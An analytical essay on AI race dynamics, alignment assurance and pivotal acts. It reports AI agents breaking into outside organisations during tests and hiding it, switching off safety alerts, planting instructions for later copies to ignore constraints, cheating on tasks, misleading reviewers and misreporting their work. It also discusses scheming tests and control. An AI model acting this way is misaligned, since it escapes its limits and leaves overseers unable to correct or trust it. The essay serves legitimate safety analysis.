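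With a margin of 0.3 and enmity of 1, for example, the leader's level of care is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can double its care, and the chance of disaster drops to 40%. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely careful. So the more the teams mind each other winning, the larger the lead needed for safety.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding more teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. They found that the danger also grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. One possible reason is that a team that knows it is only slightly behind can see that cutting safety a little would put it in front. By this reasoning, public rankings of AI models could make a race worse, although outsiders need the same rankings to judge whether a company has a long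 enough lead to slow down.

Unlike these teams, real companies make many decisions over several years, can negotiate, and may lose customers if their products misbehave. These differences could make them more careful than the teams in the model. But the incentive to cut corners in the model comes from the assumption that the first powerful AI settles everything. One version of the single-developer strategy relies on the same assumption, so someone who favors that version can't easily dismiss the incentive.

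### What companies did in 2026

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Karnofsky's minefield argument could justify this change. But if leads last only weeks, a company with this policy will seldom have to pause.

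Even so, both Anthropic and OpenAI held back some of their work within months. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. The company announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

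OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it stopped training its most capable models altogether. It resumed on 1 October, after tightening security and blocking internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, as The Tribune reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

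These decisions are evidence that companies will sometimes give up time in a race. The companies stopped work they badly wanted to do, though no law forced them to. But they paused after things had gone wrong, and they used much of the time for repairs. That is different from a company that has built a powerful system, believes it is ahead and spends months checking whether the system is aligned. OpenAI's September pause was also shorter than the 16 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GPT-5.5. And when OpenAI paused training in August, its closest rival was also holding back work, so neither risked losing as much ground as a company that stops alone.

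Outsiders also have difficulty telling how well a company has used a pause. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found vulnerabilities affecting OpenAI's production safeguards. OpenAI later reported that it had patched all of them, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic went further on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, from November to January, and had paused the general release of new advanced models. In the meantime, it was moving technical staff to safety, security and alignment. Amodei described the delay as proactive, not a response to a particular danger. Six weeks is nearly as long as a model typically stays at the top of Epoch's index, so this is the closest any company has publicly come to using its lead for safety. Anthropic did it less than two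 weeks after its stock market debut, when new shareholders might have wanted it to move faster.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained AI to research future models. This limits internal deployment, which a pause in public releases would not affect. If the new model would make research ten times as fast, waiting 14 days would mean giving up almost five months of progress at the old pace, and the rule would be much harder to keep than it is now.

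Amodei wants the AI industry to slow down but not stop. In an essay quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

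How long a slowdown could last on these terms depends on who takes part. If one American company stops alone, its American rivals may overtake it within weeks. If all the leading American companies stopped together, they might have about six months before a Chinese company caught up. In Epoch's data, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro had six months earlier. The six-month estimate assumes that nobody steals the American models and that Chinese developers have no unreleased models that are much better. A company that wants months rather than weeks for safety work would therefore need an agreement with its closest rivals first.

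## Can a developer know its AI is aligned before releasing it?

If a company wins a few months for safety work, it then has to decide when that work is finished, and no existing test can settle the question. Developers can catch and correct a good deal of bad behaviour, but they can't yet show that a system which behaves well under observation would also behave well with real power. They lack assurance, meaning evidence that a given AI system is aligned.

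### Why passing a test proves little

Developers now run into a version of Karnofsky's King Lear problem, which was a thought experiment in 2022. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, to look for "scheming", which means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another aim. OpenAI and Apollo counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. OpenAI then trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and think about rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

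This could be a thirtyfold improvement in honesty, but the models may also have become better at noticing when they were being tested, which OpenAI acknowledged might have distorted the results. Rare but serious failures remained. The researchers also relied on the models' "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which is useful only if it reflects what the model is doing.

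Passing an alignment test is strong evidence of alignment only if a misaligned system would rarely pass. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system is misaligned, and that an aligned system always passes. If a misaligned system would pass only 5% of the time, a pass cuts the chance of misalignment to about 1%. If a misaligned system can recognise the test and would pass 90% of the time, a pass cuts the chance only to about 18%.

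More tests help only if they would catch a misaligned system for different reasons. A misaligned system with an even chance of passing each of ten independent tests would pass them all about once in a thousand tries. But if it passes by recognising artificial situations, and all ten tests are artificial in the same way, ten passes are little more evidence of alignment than one.

The most informative test of an AI's alignment would be to put it in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can't do this safely. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on deliberately misaligned models, and probes of a model's internal workings. Then they have to judge what the results imply about a situation that none of the substitutes reproduces. Making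 AI more capable is easier in this respect, because researchers can directly measure what they want.

Other sciences have recovered from bad judgment because later experiments exposed it. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at AISI, give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light. Physicists eventually gave up the idea because of new experiments and a better theory, and the mistake did no great harm in the meantime. But an alignment researcher who is wrong about a powerful system might find out only after its release.

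### Train, audit, rewind, repeat

Anthropic doesn't expect to understand alignment well enough, soon enough, to predict whether a particular attempt will work. Its *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes relying on trial and error, with enough safeguards to catch the errors. The title refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter.

The developer trains a model to be helpful and honest, and audits it at several points during training. Auditors try to provoke bad behaviour, look inside the model for signs of hidden aims, and use prompts that take it out of its usual role as an assistant. If they find a warning sign, the developer looks for the likely cause, which might be as simple as a task that rewarded the wrong thing. It then returns to a point in training before the problem began and tries again. Once the warning signs stop, the developer deploys the model internally and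 externally, and keeps monitoring it.

This works only if the loop reaches a clean result after a fairly small number of rounds, and if a model with a clean result is very likely to be aligned. Anthropic supports the second condition by arguing that a model of roughly human ability would find it extremely hard to get past half a dozen different safeguards. It would have to plan harm without leaving a trace in its written reasoning or its internal workings, and tell real opportunities to do harm from the many fake ones. Anthropic added that, as of 2025, it had seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught. This is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic could not have counted a model that was still successfully hiding its aims.

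Retraining until a model passes an audit also becomes less reliable as alignment gets harder. Suppose that half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, that aligned models always pass the audit, and that 2% of misaligned ones also pass. The first model to pass then has about a 2% chance of being misaligned. If only 2% of attempts produce an aligned model, the same audit leaves about a 50% chance that the first model to pass is misaligned. A company can't directly observe how often its attempts succeed, but the number of failed audits is a clue, since it should expect to need about two attempts in the first case and about 25 in the second.

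Anthropic recognises this problem, which it calls selection pressure. It thinks a developer with excellent and varied safeguards could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without undermining them, whereas one with only two or three might go wrong after a handful. It also admits many warning signs will be ambiguous, because testers often can't tell an honest mistake from a pattern of bad intent.

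Anthropic also expects both of the plan's assumptions to start failing once AI systems reason much better than people do. It hopes that by then, trustworthy AIs of about human level will be doing much of the safety research. So even if the plan succeeds, it produces a reliable research assistant, and a single developer may need something considerably stronger to protect the rest of the world.

Under the plan, developers still need enough time to align their AI. Anthropic says that if alignment turns out to be slow and expensive, competitors and regulators will have to give developers as long as it takes. It also says that how deeply a company should investigate a warning sign depends partly on whether others are already taking much greater risks. This is a reasonable policy for a company in a race, but it means the standard of proof falls as competitors take greater risks.

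### Letting AI do the research

The best evidence that AI can help with alignment comes from an experiment at Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

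For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on a single chip and shared its score with the others. The agents knew which benchmarks they had to improve but never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one more benchmark secret from them. On that hidden benchmark, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over to other tests, so a good score on a single test may mean only that a model has learned that test.

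Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair comparison. The humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150, so it was partly luck. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person, and at that price a developer can afford to try many ideas.

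A smaller experiment came closer to testing whether one AI can align a more capable one, as the single-developer strategy requires. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit covering the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This is impressive for 60 hours' work, but the early version had already had some alignment training, and Opus 4.8 was barely more capable than Sonnet 5, at 158 against 156 on Epoch's index.

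Monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, but eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer. Chen and colleagues reported none of the 39 methods. However, Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cheating, so the 39 would not include any cheating that fooled another copy of the model.

Bowkis and colleagues worry about alignment problems that have no benchmark. They argue that AI systems doing research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if none of them intended harm. Developers train these systems to produce work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones reviewers miss. Some will be errors that no person would make. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model under test that it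 is being checked for scheming. Because copies of one model share blind spots, a thousand studies by those copies may provide far less independent evidence than a thousand studies by different people.

Current systems give some grounds for this concern. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time when given impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. People can still catch most lies of this kind fairly easily, but a false claim that a new alignment method works would be much harder to catch.

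Errors could also accumulate. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI helps show that the next is safe. If each assessment independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 60%. A single mistake could put a misaligned system in charge of assessing its successors.

The two groups don't really disagree, because Chen and colleagues cite this objection and limit their claim to failures that benchmarks or auditing tools can measure. They also expect alignment research to slow down as the remaining failures become ones that appear only over days of work by an AI agent, while capabilities research continues to get faster feedback. Deciding whether to believe the results may therefore be the hardest part of a safety programme to speed up.

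### What OpenAI's tests caught

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the model in September 2026 because it had behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor and had sometimes described its own actions inaccurately. The model also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user.

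The model had become better at complex work at the same time, and the two changes may be related. In Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes how hard it is to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles. Customers want an AI that doesn't give up easily, but up to a point, that is the same trait that leads it to ignore a boundary.

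OpenAI's next steps look much like Anthropic's loop. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to look for the root cause and retrain the same underlying model with rewards for the right behaviour. The case is good evidence that tests can catch a misbehaving model and that a company will sometimes act on the result at a commercial cost. It is much weaker evidence about models that pass. If the retrained version does well on the same tests, it may have become more honest or only learned what the testers look for.

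OpenAI has not claimed to have solved the problem. Earlier that month it published six reports on unexpected behaviour over the previous half-year. In one case, a model wrote instructions into its task summaries telling later versions of itself to disregard their normal constraints, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI details six cases of AI models exhibiting 'misaligned' behavior*. OpenAI cautioned that such cases don't show how common misalignment is, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). But it said the industry hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

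Monitoring is supposed to catch what the tests miss, but it has problems too. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened and switched off alerts in a system meant to flag misbehaviour. The company had no satisfying explanation yet, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. In the same article, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. If they are right, premise 3 is too weak, because a developer would need to understand its system as well as align it.

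Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use "safety cases", which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about how risky something is. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and describes full safety cases as a goal.

A project that began in November gives an idea of what such a case would have to establish. Apollo Research, one of four outside assessors working with OpenAI, is to examine four claims, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

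- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model reasoned about it, people would be able to detect the reasoning.

Evidence for all four would be worth far more than a good test score, partly because the first concerns how a bad aim might arise and the others how it might show. October's incident makes the third look doubtful. Even so, a model could satisfy all four and still behave badly in a situation that has never come up.

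### The danger before release

All this would matter less if a company could keep an unproven system safely in-house until it was sure the system was aligned. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), from Apollo Research, explains why it may not be able to. The researchers expect companies to deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and perhaps never release them, because an AI that speeds up research may be worth more to its developer as a secret advantage than as a product.

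Stix and colleagues (2025) are most concerned that a company could unknowingly use a scheming AI to automate its research, possibly even in place of its own safety researchers. The AI would then have access to computing power, code and the training of its successors. It might also have fewer safeguards and more permissions inside the company than the version customers use. When they wrote, there appeared to be no rules governing this kind of use.

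The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 were more basic, because they happened while the companies were still testing the systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, and they tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI later said its models had also escaped other tests and broken into outside services. According to Engadget, these included Australia's public health insurance system, a service for distributing Ruby software, and a German coding forum. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has yet decided whether that description is fair.

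These cases cast doubt on the idea that mistakes in the laboratory do little harm. To find out whether a system has a dangerous skill, a company has to let it use that skill on something, and an escape can do more harm when the test is more realistic. A very artificial test is safer, but the system is more likely to recognize it as a test.

Custody still helped in one way, because it let developers stop what they were doing. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training, and that summer OpenAI also took an unreleased model offline after it caused serious problems in internal use, and built new safeguards for it. Mowshowitz praised that decision in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, but he distinguished between using repeated trials to find an underlying problem and repeatedly patching the same symptom, which he compared to sitting on a time bomb. Outsiders can't easily tell which of the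 two a company is doing.

So custody makes it easier to correct an AI but doesn't reliably contain it, and developers need some assurance well before release. OpenAI has moved in this direction. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out a plan to contain models during research, test their alignment and monitor them closely during internal use, and add protections against misuse at release. Yet when Jain explained the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, she said OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. This makes sense for protecting customers, but a system that could sabotage its successor's training should meet at least as high a bar when it starts work inside the company.

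### Can release make AI safer?

Some people think developers learn how to make AI safe by releasing it, and so object to keeping it in-house until it is safe. This objection is most serious for Safe Superintelligence, whose plan is closer than any other company's to the pure single-developer strategy. The company was founded by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024. It has raised $3 billion and plans no quick products. The Decoder describes its plan as a "straight shot", in which the company does its research in seclusion until it has a superintelligence that is safe and mature.

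In an interview released on 25 November 2025 (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether the straight shot was still the plan. Sutskever answered "Maybe". He liked being free of the market's "rat race", which forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance, because people, including most who work on AI, can't imagine very powerful systems until they see them. He expected that seeing them would make companies more careful and governments more willing to act.

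Patel couldn't think of another branch of engineering in which people had made a product safe mostly by thinking about it. Aircraft crash less often than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find, largely because people used both, noticed failures and fixed them.

Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, so the choice is what to release first. He imagines a superintelligence as like a brilliant 15-year-old, eager to learn but without much knowledge, that would learn its jobs after deployment. This creates another problem for premise 3, because if the system keeps learning, a year later it will be somewhat different from the one the company tested, and the original evidence will gradually go out of date.

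Patel's comparison works for failures that appear early and do limited damage. After a crash, engineers can fix the rest of the fleet. Most AI failures in 2026 were of this kind, and developers learned from them. The comparison is much less helpful for a system that behaves well until it has enough power to stop anyone correcting it, because its years of good service would look the same as an aligned system's.

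Gradual release also creates a problem for the single-developer strategy, because a company that needs to release its AI to learn how to make it safe can't finish the safety work first. Sutskever doesn't seem to expect one company to determine the outcome alone. He thought several developers would most likely build such systems at roughly the same time, and said it would be good if the most powerful ones were restrained in some way, perhaps by an agreement.

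### The dangerous valley

Partial success at alignment can make things worse. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. This happens because the developer bears only part of the harm from a disaster.

Suppose a company would earn $10 billion by releasing an AI and would lose $100 billion, everything it has, in a disaster. On average, it gains from release if the chance of disaster is below 10%. The public as a whole would gain $50 billion from the release but lose $10 trillion in a disaster, so on average it gains only if the chance is below 0.5%. Now suppose alignment research cuts the chance from 20% to 5%. The company now releases an AI it would otherwise have held back, and the public is worse off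 by an average of $450 billion. If the research had continued until the chance was 0.1%, the release would have benefited both the company and the public on average.

A company acting in good faith can also end up in the valley if it underestimates the risk. Guest and colleagues call this a false sense of security. A technique that removes the visible signs of misalignment may reduce a company's estimate of the danger much more than it reduces the danger itself. They suggest the world may have benefited when Microsoft didn't use existing techniques to make its Bing chatbot behave better. The chatbot's strange conduct did little harm and made more people aware of the problem.

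Competition makes the valley harder to avoid. A company that expects a rival to release something similar in a few weeks may lose much of its $10 billion by waiting. It can also tell itself, perhaps correctly, that the rival's system will be more dangerous than its own. Guest and colleagues suggest licences that would let regulators block a release when the risk exceeds what society is willing to accept. That would take the final decision away from the developer, which the single-developer strategy was meant to avoid.

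The case of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company in this position doesn't always release its model. But a model that misreports its own work is also a worse product, so OpenAI had some commercial reason to be cautious. The decision would be much harder if customers loved the model and it had passed every test, but the developer still wasn't sure it was aligned.

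## What would the developer do with an aligned AI?

Suppose one developer builds an aligned AI and has good evidence that it is aligned. Other developers can still build a misaligned one, so the first developer has to use its AI to protect everybody else. Say five more developers build equally powerful systems over the next two years, and each has an independent 5% chance of getting alignment badly wrong. The chance that at least one of them does is about 23%, and it rises with every new developer.

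The developer could use its AI to stop its rivals by force, to make the world harder to harm, or to strike a deal with those rivals from a position of strength.

### The pivotal act

The idea of a pivotal act, a single action that prevents anyone else from causing an AI catastrophe, comes from Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI. Such an act can be nonviolent. In one early example, an AI works out how to scan the brains of fifty researchers and run them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. In a month, each researcher could do more than 800 years of work on alignment. But they might still fail, and even if they succeeded, someone would have to get other developers to use the result.

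MIRI (2017) made its plan by working backwards from a good future. It thought that people who rushed to settle humanity's long-run future would probably make terrible mistakes, so humanity would need a stable period to think. Before that, somebody would have to end the "acute risk period", in which AI could destroy humanity at any time. MIRI expected this to require a new technology, invented by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as generally capable as people.

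MIRI wanted the AGI to have only the capabilities it needed for this job, because each extra one would make it harder to align. The project building it would need excellent security, trustworthy leadership, a commitment to the common good and a long enough lead to do substantial safety work. MIRI didn't believe any existing project met all its conditions.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that the act would have to be drastic. He supposed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. He compared building a weak, safe AI to having a sponge, which is also very safe but doesn't stop another company from destroying the world six months later.

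His usual example of a strong enough act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that run AI. He said he didn't advocate this, and offered it as a slight overestimate of the power required. He thought every act that would work was too far outside acceptable opinion to discuss. Burning the chips once wouldn't be enough, because factories would make more, so the AI would also have to prevent people from building or using new ones.

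Yudkowsky concluded that there are no "pivotal weak acts". If an AI is too weak to be dangerous, it can't do much that people couldn't do already, and people have no way to stop every other AI project. If it is strong enough to stop them, it is also strong enough to kill everyone if its developer has made a mistake. The developer also can't let the AI learn to destroy the world's chips through thousands of failed attempts, as it could with a game, because people would notice.

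This argument overlooks that an AI no cleverer than its users can still do far more work than they can. Thousands of copies of a competent security engineer could fix flaws that nobody has had time to fix. But patching other people's software doesn't stop the next company from training a misaligned AI, and it is hard to think of anything a weak AI could do that would. Perhaps it could produce evidence of danger alarming enough to make governments step in, but that would still rely on coordination.

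Of the three options, only a pivotal act could avoid coordination while the danger lasts. But it replaces agreement with force, and someone has to keep enforcing the result. The coordination problem then returns in MIRI's stable period, which is meant for people with different values to decide on a future together.

### Critch's objection

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks that merely planning a pivotal act is harmful. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he imagined an organisation that plans to use AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. He counted as force anything that violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication, even if nobody is physically hurt. Hacking a rival's computers, destroying its chips with tiny robots and flooding the media with propaganda against it would all qualify.

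Critch expected the damage to start years before the act. The organisation would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as opponents, and outsiders would become reluctant to work with it. As it grew, its own staff would start to suspect one another of disloyalty. If it obtained a powerful technology, it would be under pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves. Those competitors would hear about the plan from people who changed jobs and would race harder out of fear. In terms of the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, the plan raises enmity, so the leader needs a longer lead to take the same care.

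Critch agreed that one unsafe project could cause human extinction and that the world can't let every project carry on. He denied that the first developer to build safe AGI must therefore stop the others itself. Well before it has AGI, a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential people outside the industry, who can then help regulate the industry. Critch even wanted humanity to develop ways of destroying dangerous AI hardware in an emergency, but he didn't want AI companies planning to use them.

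One commenter replied that supporters of pivotal acts disagree because they are much more pessimistic about persuading the world's institutions, not because they are making a logical mistake. The commenter added that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Another critic suggested that people on Critch's side first get a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, since that ought to be vastly easier than controlling AI.

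Critch answered the pessimists with an example in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). He imagined an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can disable computers running rogue AI with electromagnetic pulses. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but what Critch called a pivotal process if many states and companies each built part of it. He thought a process would be safer because the world would change a piece at a time, and easier because nobody would be constantly alarmed about one group's plans.

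Yudkowsky asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he talked about burning GPUs to be frank that such plans are scary, and that vague plans only sound less scary. His questions are good, and Critch's short example doesn't answer them. But a single company that tried to impose the same system would face the same questions, and would have to answer them without anyone's consent.

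Some people reject the concept of a pivotal act because nobody has ever performed one and complicated problems are rarely solved by a single heroic deed. In *Pivotal acts means something specific*, one participant replied that we can't tell from such general rules whether AGI is an exception. That is fair, but it only shows that a pivotal act is possible, and a company would need much better reasons to risk the world by attempting one.

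MIRI used to put much more hope in aligned AI than in an international agreement as a way to stop dangerous AI from spreading, because such an agreement is obviously hard to enact and enforce (MIRI, 2024). It changed its mind after losing hope that researchers would solve alignment in time, and after finding the public and policymakers more receptive than it had expected. It now wants the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, which it considers very unlikely to work, but less unlikely than any other plan it knows of.

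People who think alignment is easier than MIRI does could still favour a pivotal act. But if alignment is easy enough for a company to trust its AI with that much power, its rivals can probably align theirs too, with some help. Offering them that help, and having someone check that they use it, is a much less dangerous first step.

### Magma and its helpers

Karnofsky's imaginary company, Magma, relies mainly on defensive deployment. In his nearcast, Magma has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year. It probably has between six months and two years before anyone else might deploy such a system.

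Karnofsky gives Magma a partner called IAIA, an outside body that tracks AI projects and acts against dangerous ones. IAIA could be anything from a private non-profit to a treaty-backed international agency. He assumes that both are competent and well-meaning, and that each sees the other this way. He divides the scenario into three phases, with different work for the company and for everyone else.

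| Phase | What Magma can do itself | What depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody has AI that is both transformative and reliably aligned | Work on alignment, protect its weights, share evidence about the risks | Rivals accept deals or mergers. IAIA monitors companies and presses them to improve safety and security |
| 2. Magma has such AI, but others might deploy misaligned systems | Find security flaws, improve alignment methods, look for signs of dangerous AI in data it can access | Software owners and governments use Magma's tools. IAIA sets safety requirements and can act against developers that break them |
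| 3. Misaligned AI is no longer much of a threat anywhere | Keep offering useful AI | The world deals with people who misuse aligned AI and works out how to govern itself better |

Magma could do much of this without IAIA. It could give away a cheap, reliable alignment method, and many developers would probably use it. Competition from its aligned AIs throughout the economy would also make it harder for misaligned AIs to earn money and gain influence. But Magma couldn't make a careless rival use the method or submit to inspections. In Karnofsky's scenario, IAIA might get governments to agree to inspections by withholding Magma's products from those that refuse, but this only works if Magma and IAIA cooperate.

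Magma also can't stop competing once its AI is aligned. Karnofsky wants it to keep improving its systems in the second phase so that they stay more capable than other people's less safe ones. The defence therefore depends on Magma keeping a lead that it could lose, and real developers' leads are much shorter. Even with Magma's advantages, two forecasters who extended the exercise put Magma's chances of avoiding an AI-caused existential catastrophe at only 25% and 56%.

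If defence isn't enough because a careless developer is about to release something that even the best safe AI can't contain, Karnofsky thinks IAIA should clamp down on AI development, with Magma's help. If necessary, it should use, or threaten to use, powerful new technologies, possibly including military ones. This is close to a pivotal act, except that an outside body has a central part in the decision. That body needs to exist and have enough authority before the emergency starts. In Karnofsky's scenario, it is already working in the first phase, when Magma has no aligned superhuman AI to help set it up.

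Ordinary business obstacles could also limit how much Magma protects. A commenter on *Planning for extreme AI risks*, which presents a later plan for Magma, doubted that an AI company could easily win much of the market for something like electricity-grid software. The commenter predicted that someone would suggest having the company's AI publicly hack one firm to frighten the others into installing its security tools. That would be the kind of threat Critch warned about.

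### The restricted releases of 2026

AI companies tried a small version of defensive deployment in 2026. Anthropic let partner organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix bugs, and OpenAI later gave selected users early access to the cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. Both companies wanted to give defenders a head start on attackers.

OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic announced its model. From then on, keeping these cyber skills away from attackers depended on both companies' precautions. Neither company could control downloadable models. If those stay 4 to 7 months behind on cyber skills, defenders have roughly half a year before anyone can run a comparable model without safeguards.

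Half a year is long enough to repair a lot of software, but people still have to patch the flaws an AI finds. Suppose an AI finds 95% of the serious flaws in some widely used programs, and the people responsible write and install patches for 80% of those before attackers can exploit them. About 24% of the serious flaws would still be open. A better AI can find more flaws, but the share that gets patched in time depends on thousands of companies and millions of users.

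Publishing a repair can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was, which is how GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox. So a developer that finds flaws faster than people can install the patches might make some users less safe for a while. It would do better to agree with the software's owners on when to publish repairs, which is a modest form of coordination.

These releases are encouraging for supporters of defensive deployment. Software owners have an interest in fixing their products, so the work could start without a treaty. Users can also check much of the work, because they can test whether a reported flaw lets an attacker in. A company can therefore get useful defensive work from an AI that it wouldn't trust with much power.

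Other kinds of defence would be harder. An AI might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and persuade others to take it. Secure software might stop a misaligned AI from stealing other people's computing power or attacking a power grid, but it does little to stop a company from building that AI on its own computers. Restricted releases can therefore reduce the harm a misaligned AI does and give people more time to agree on how to prevent one, though people would still need to reach that agreement.

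### A bargain from strength

A company or country that is far enough ahead could offer its rivals a deal, and might then not need to attack them or defend everyone else against them. The best-known example is in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, which former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo founded.

In this ending, the leading American company finds evidence that its most advanced AI is working against it. It shuts the system down, goes back to an earlier one and builds successors that people can monitor more easily. The US government helps it stay ahead of China by giving it computing power that belonged to other American companies. The company eventually builds an aligned superintelligence, while China has a weaker, misaligned one. The two AIs negotiate a treaty, and the Chinese AI betrays its government to get a better deal for itself.

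This is supposed to be the good ending, but to reach it the company needs government help to get its competitors' chips, and it still needs a treaty with China. The treaty is also good for the United States largely because the Chinese AI is disloyal. If China had aligned its AI, the Americans would have faced a very capable negotiator loyal to China.

According to the summary of his September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Kokotajlo called the slowdown ending a "terrifying path" and said people shouldn't aim for it, because the developers pause on their own and have to solve alignment at the last minute. If the company misses the warning signs, decides to keep going or needs a few more months than it has, the result could be catastrophic.

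Kokotajlo also had reason to doubt that the leader would stay ahead. Security staff at the leading companies had told him that the Chinese Communist Party had probably already penetrated their systems and could take what it really wanted. A rival that can steal the leader's AI has less need to accept the leader's terms. It might also sabotage the leader's project before the leader achieves dominance, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) expects states to do.

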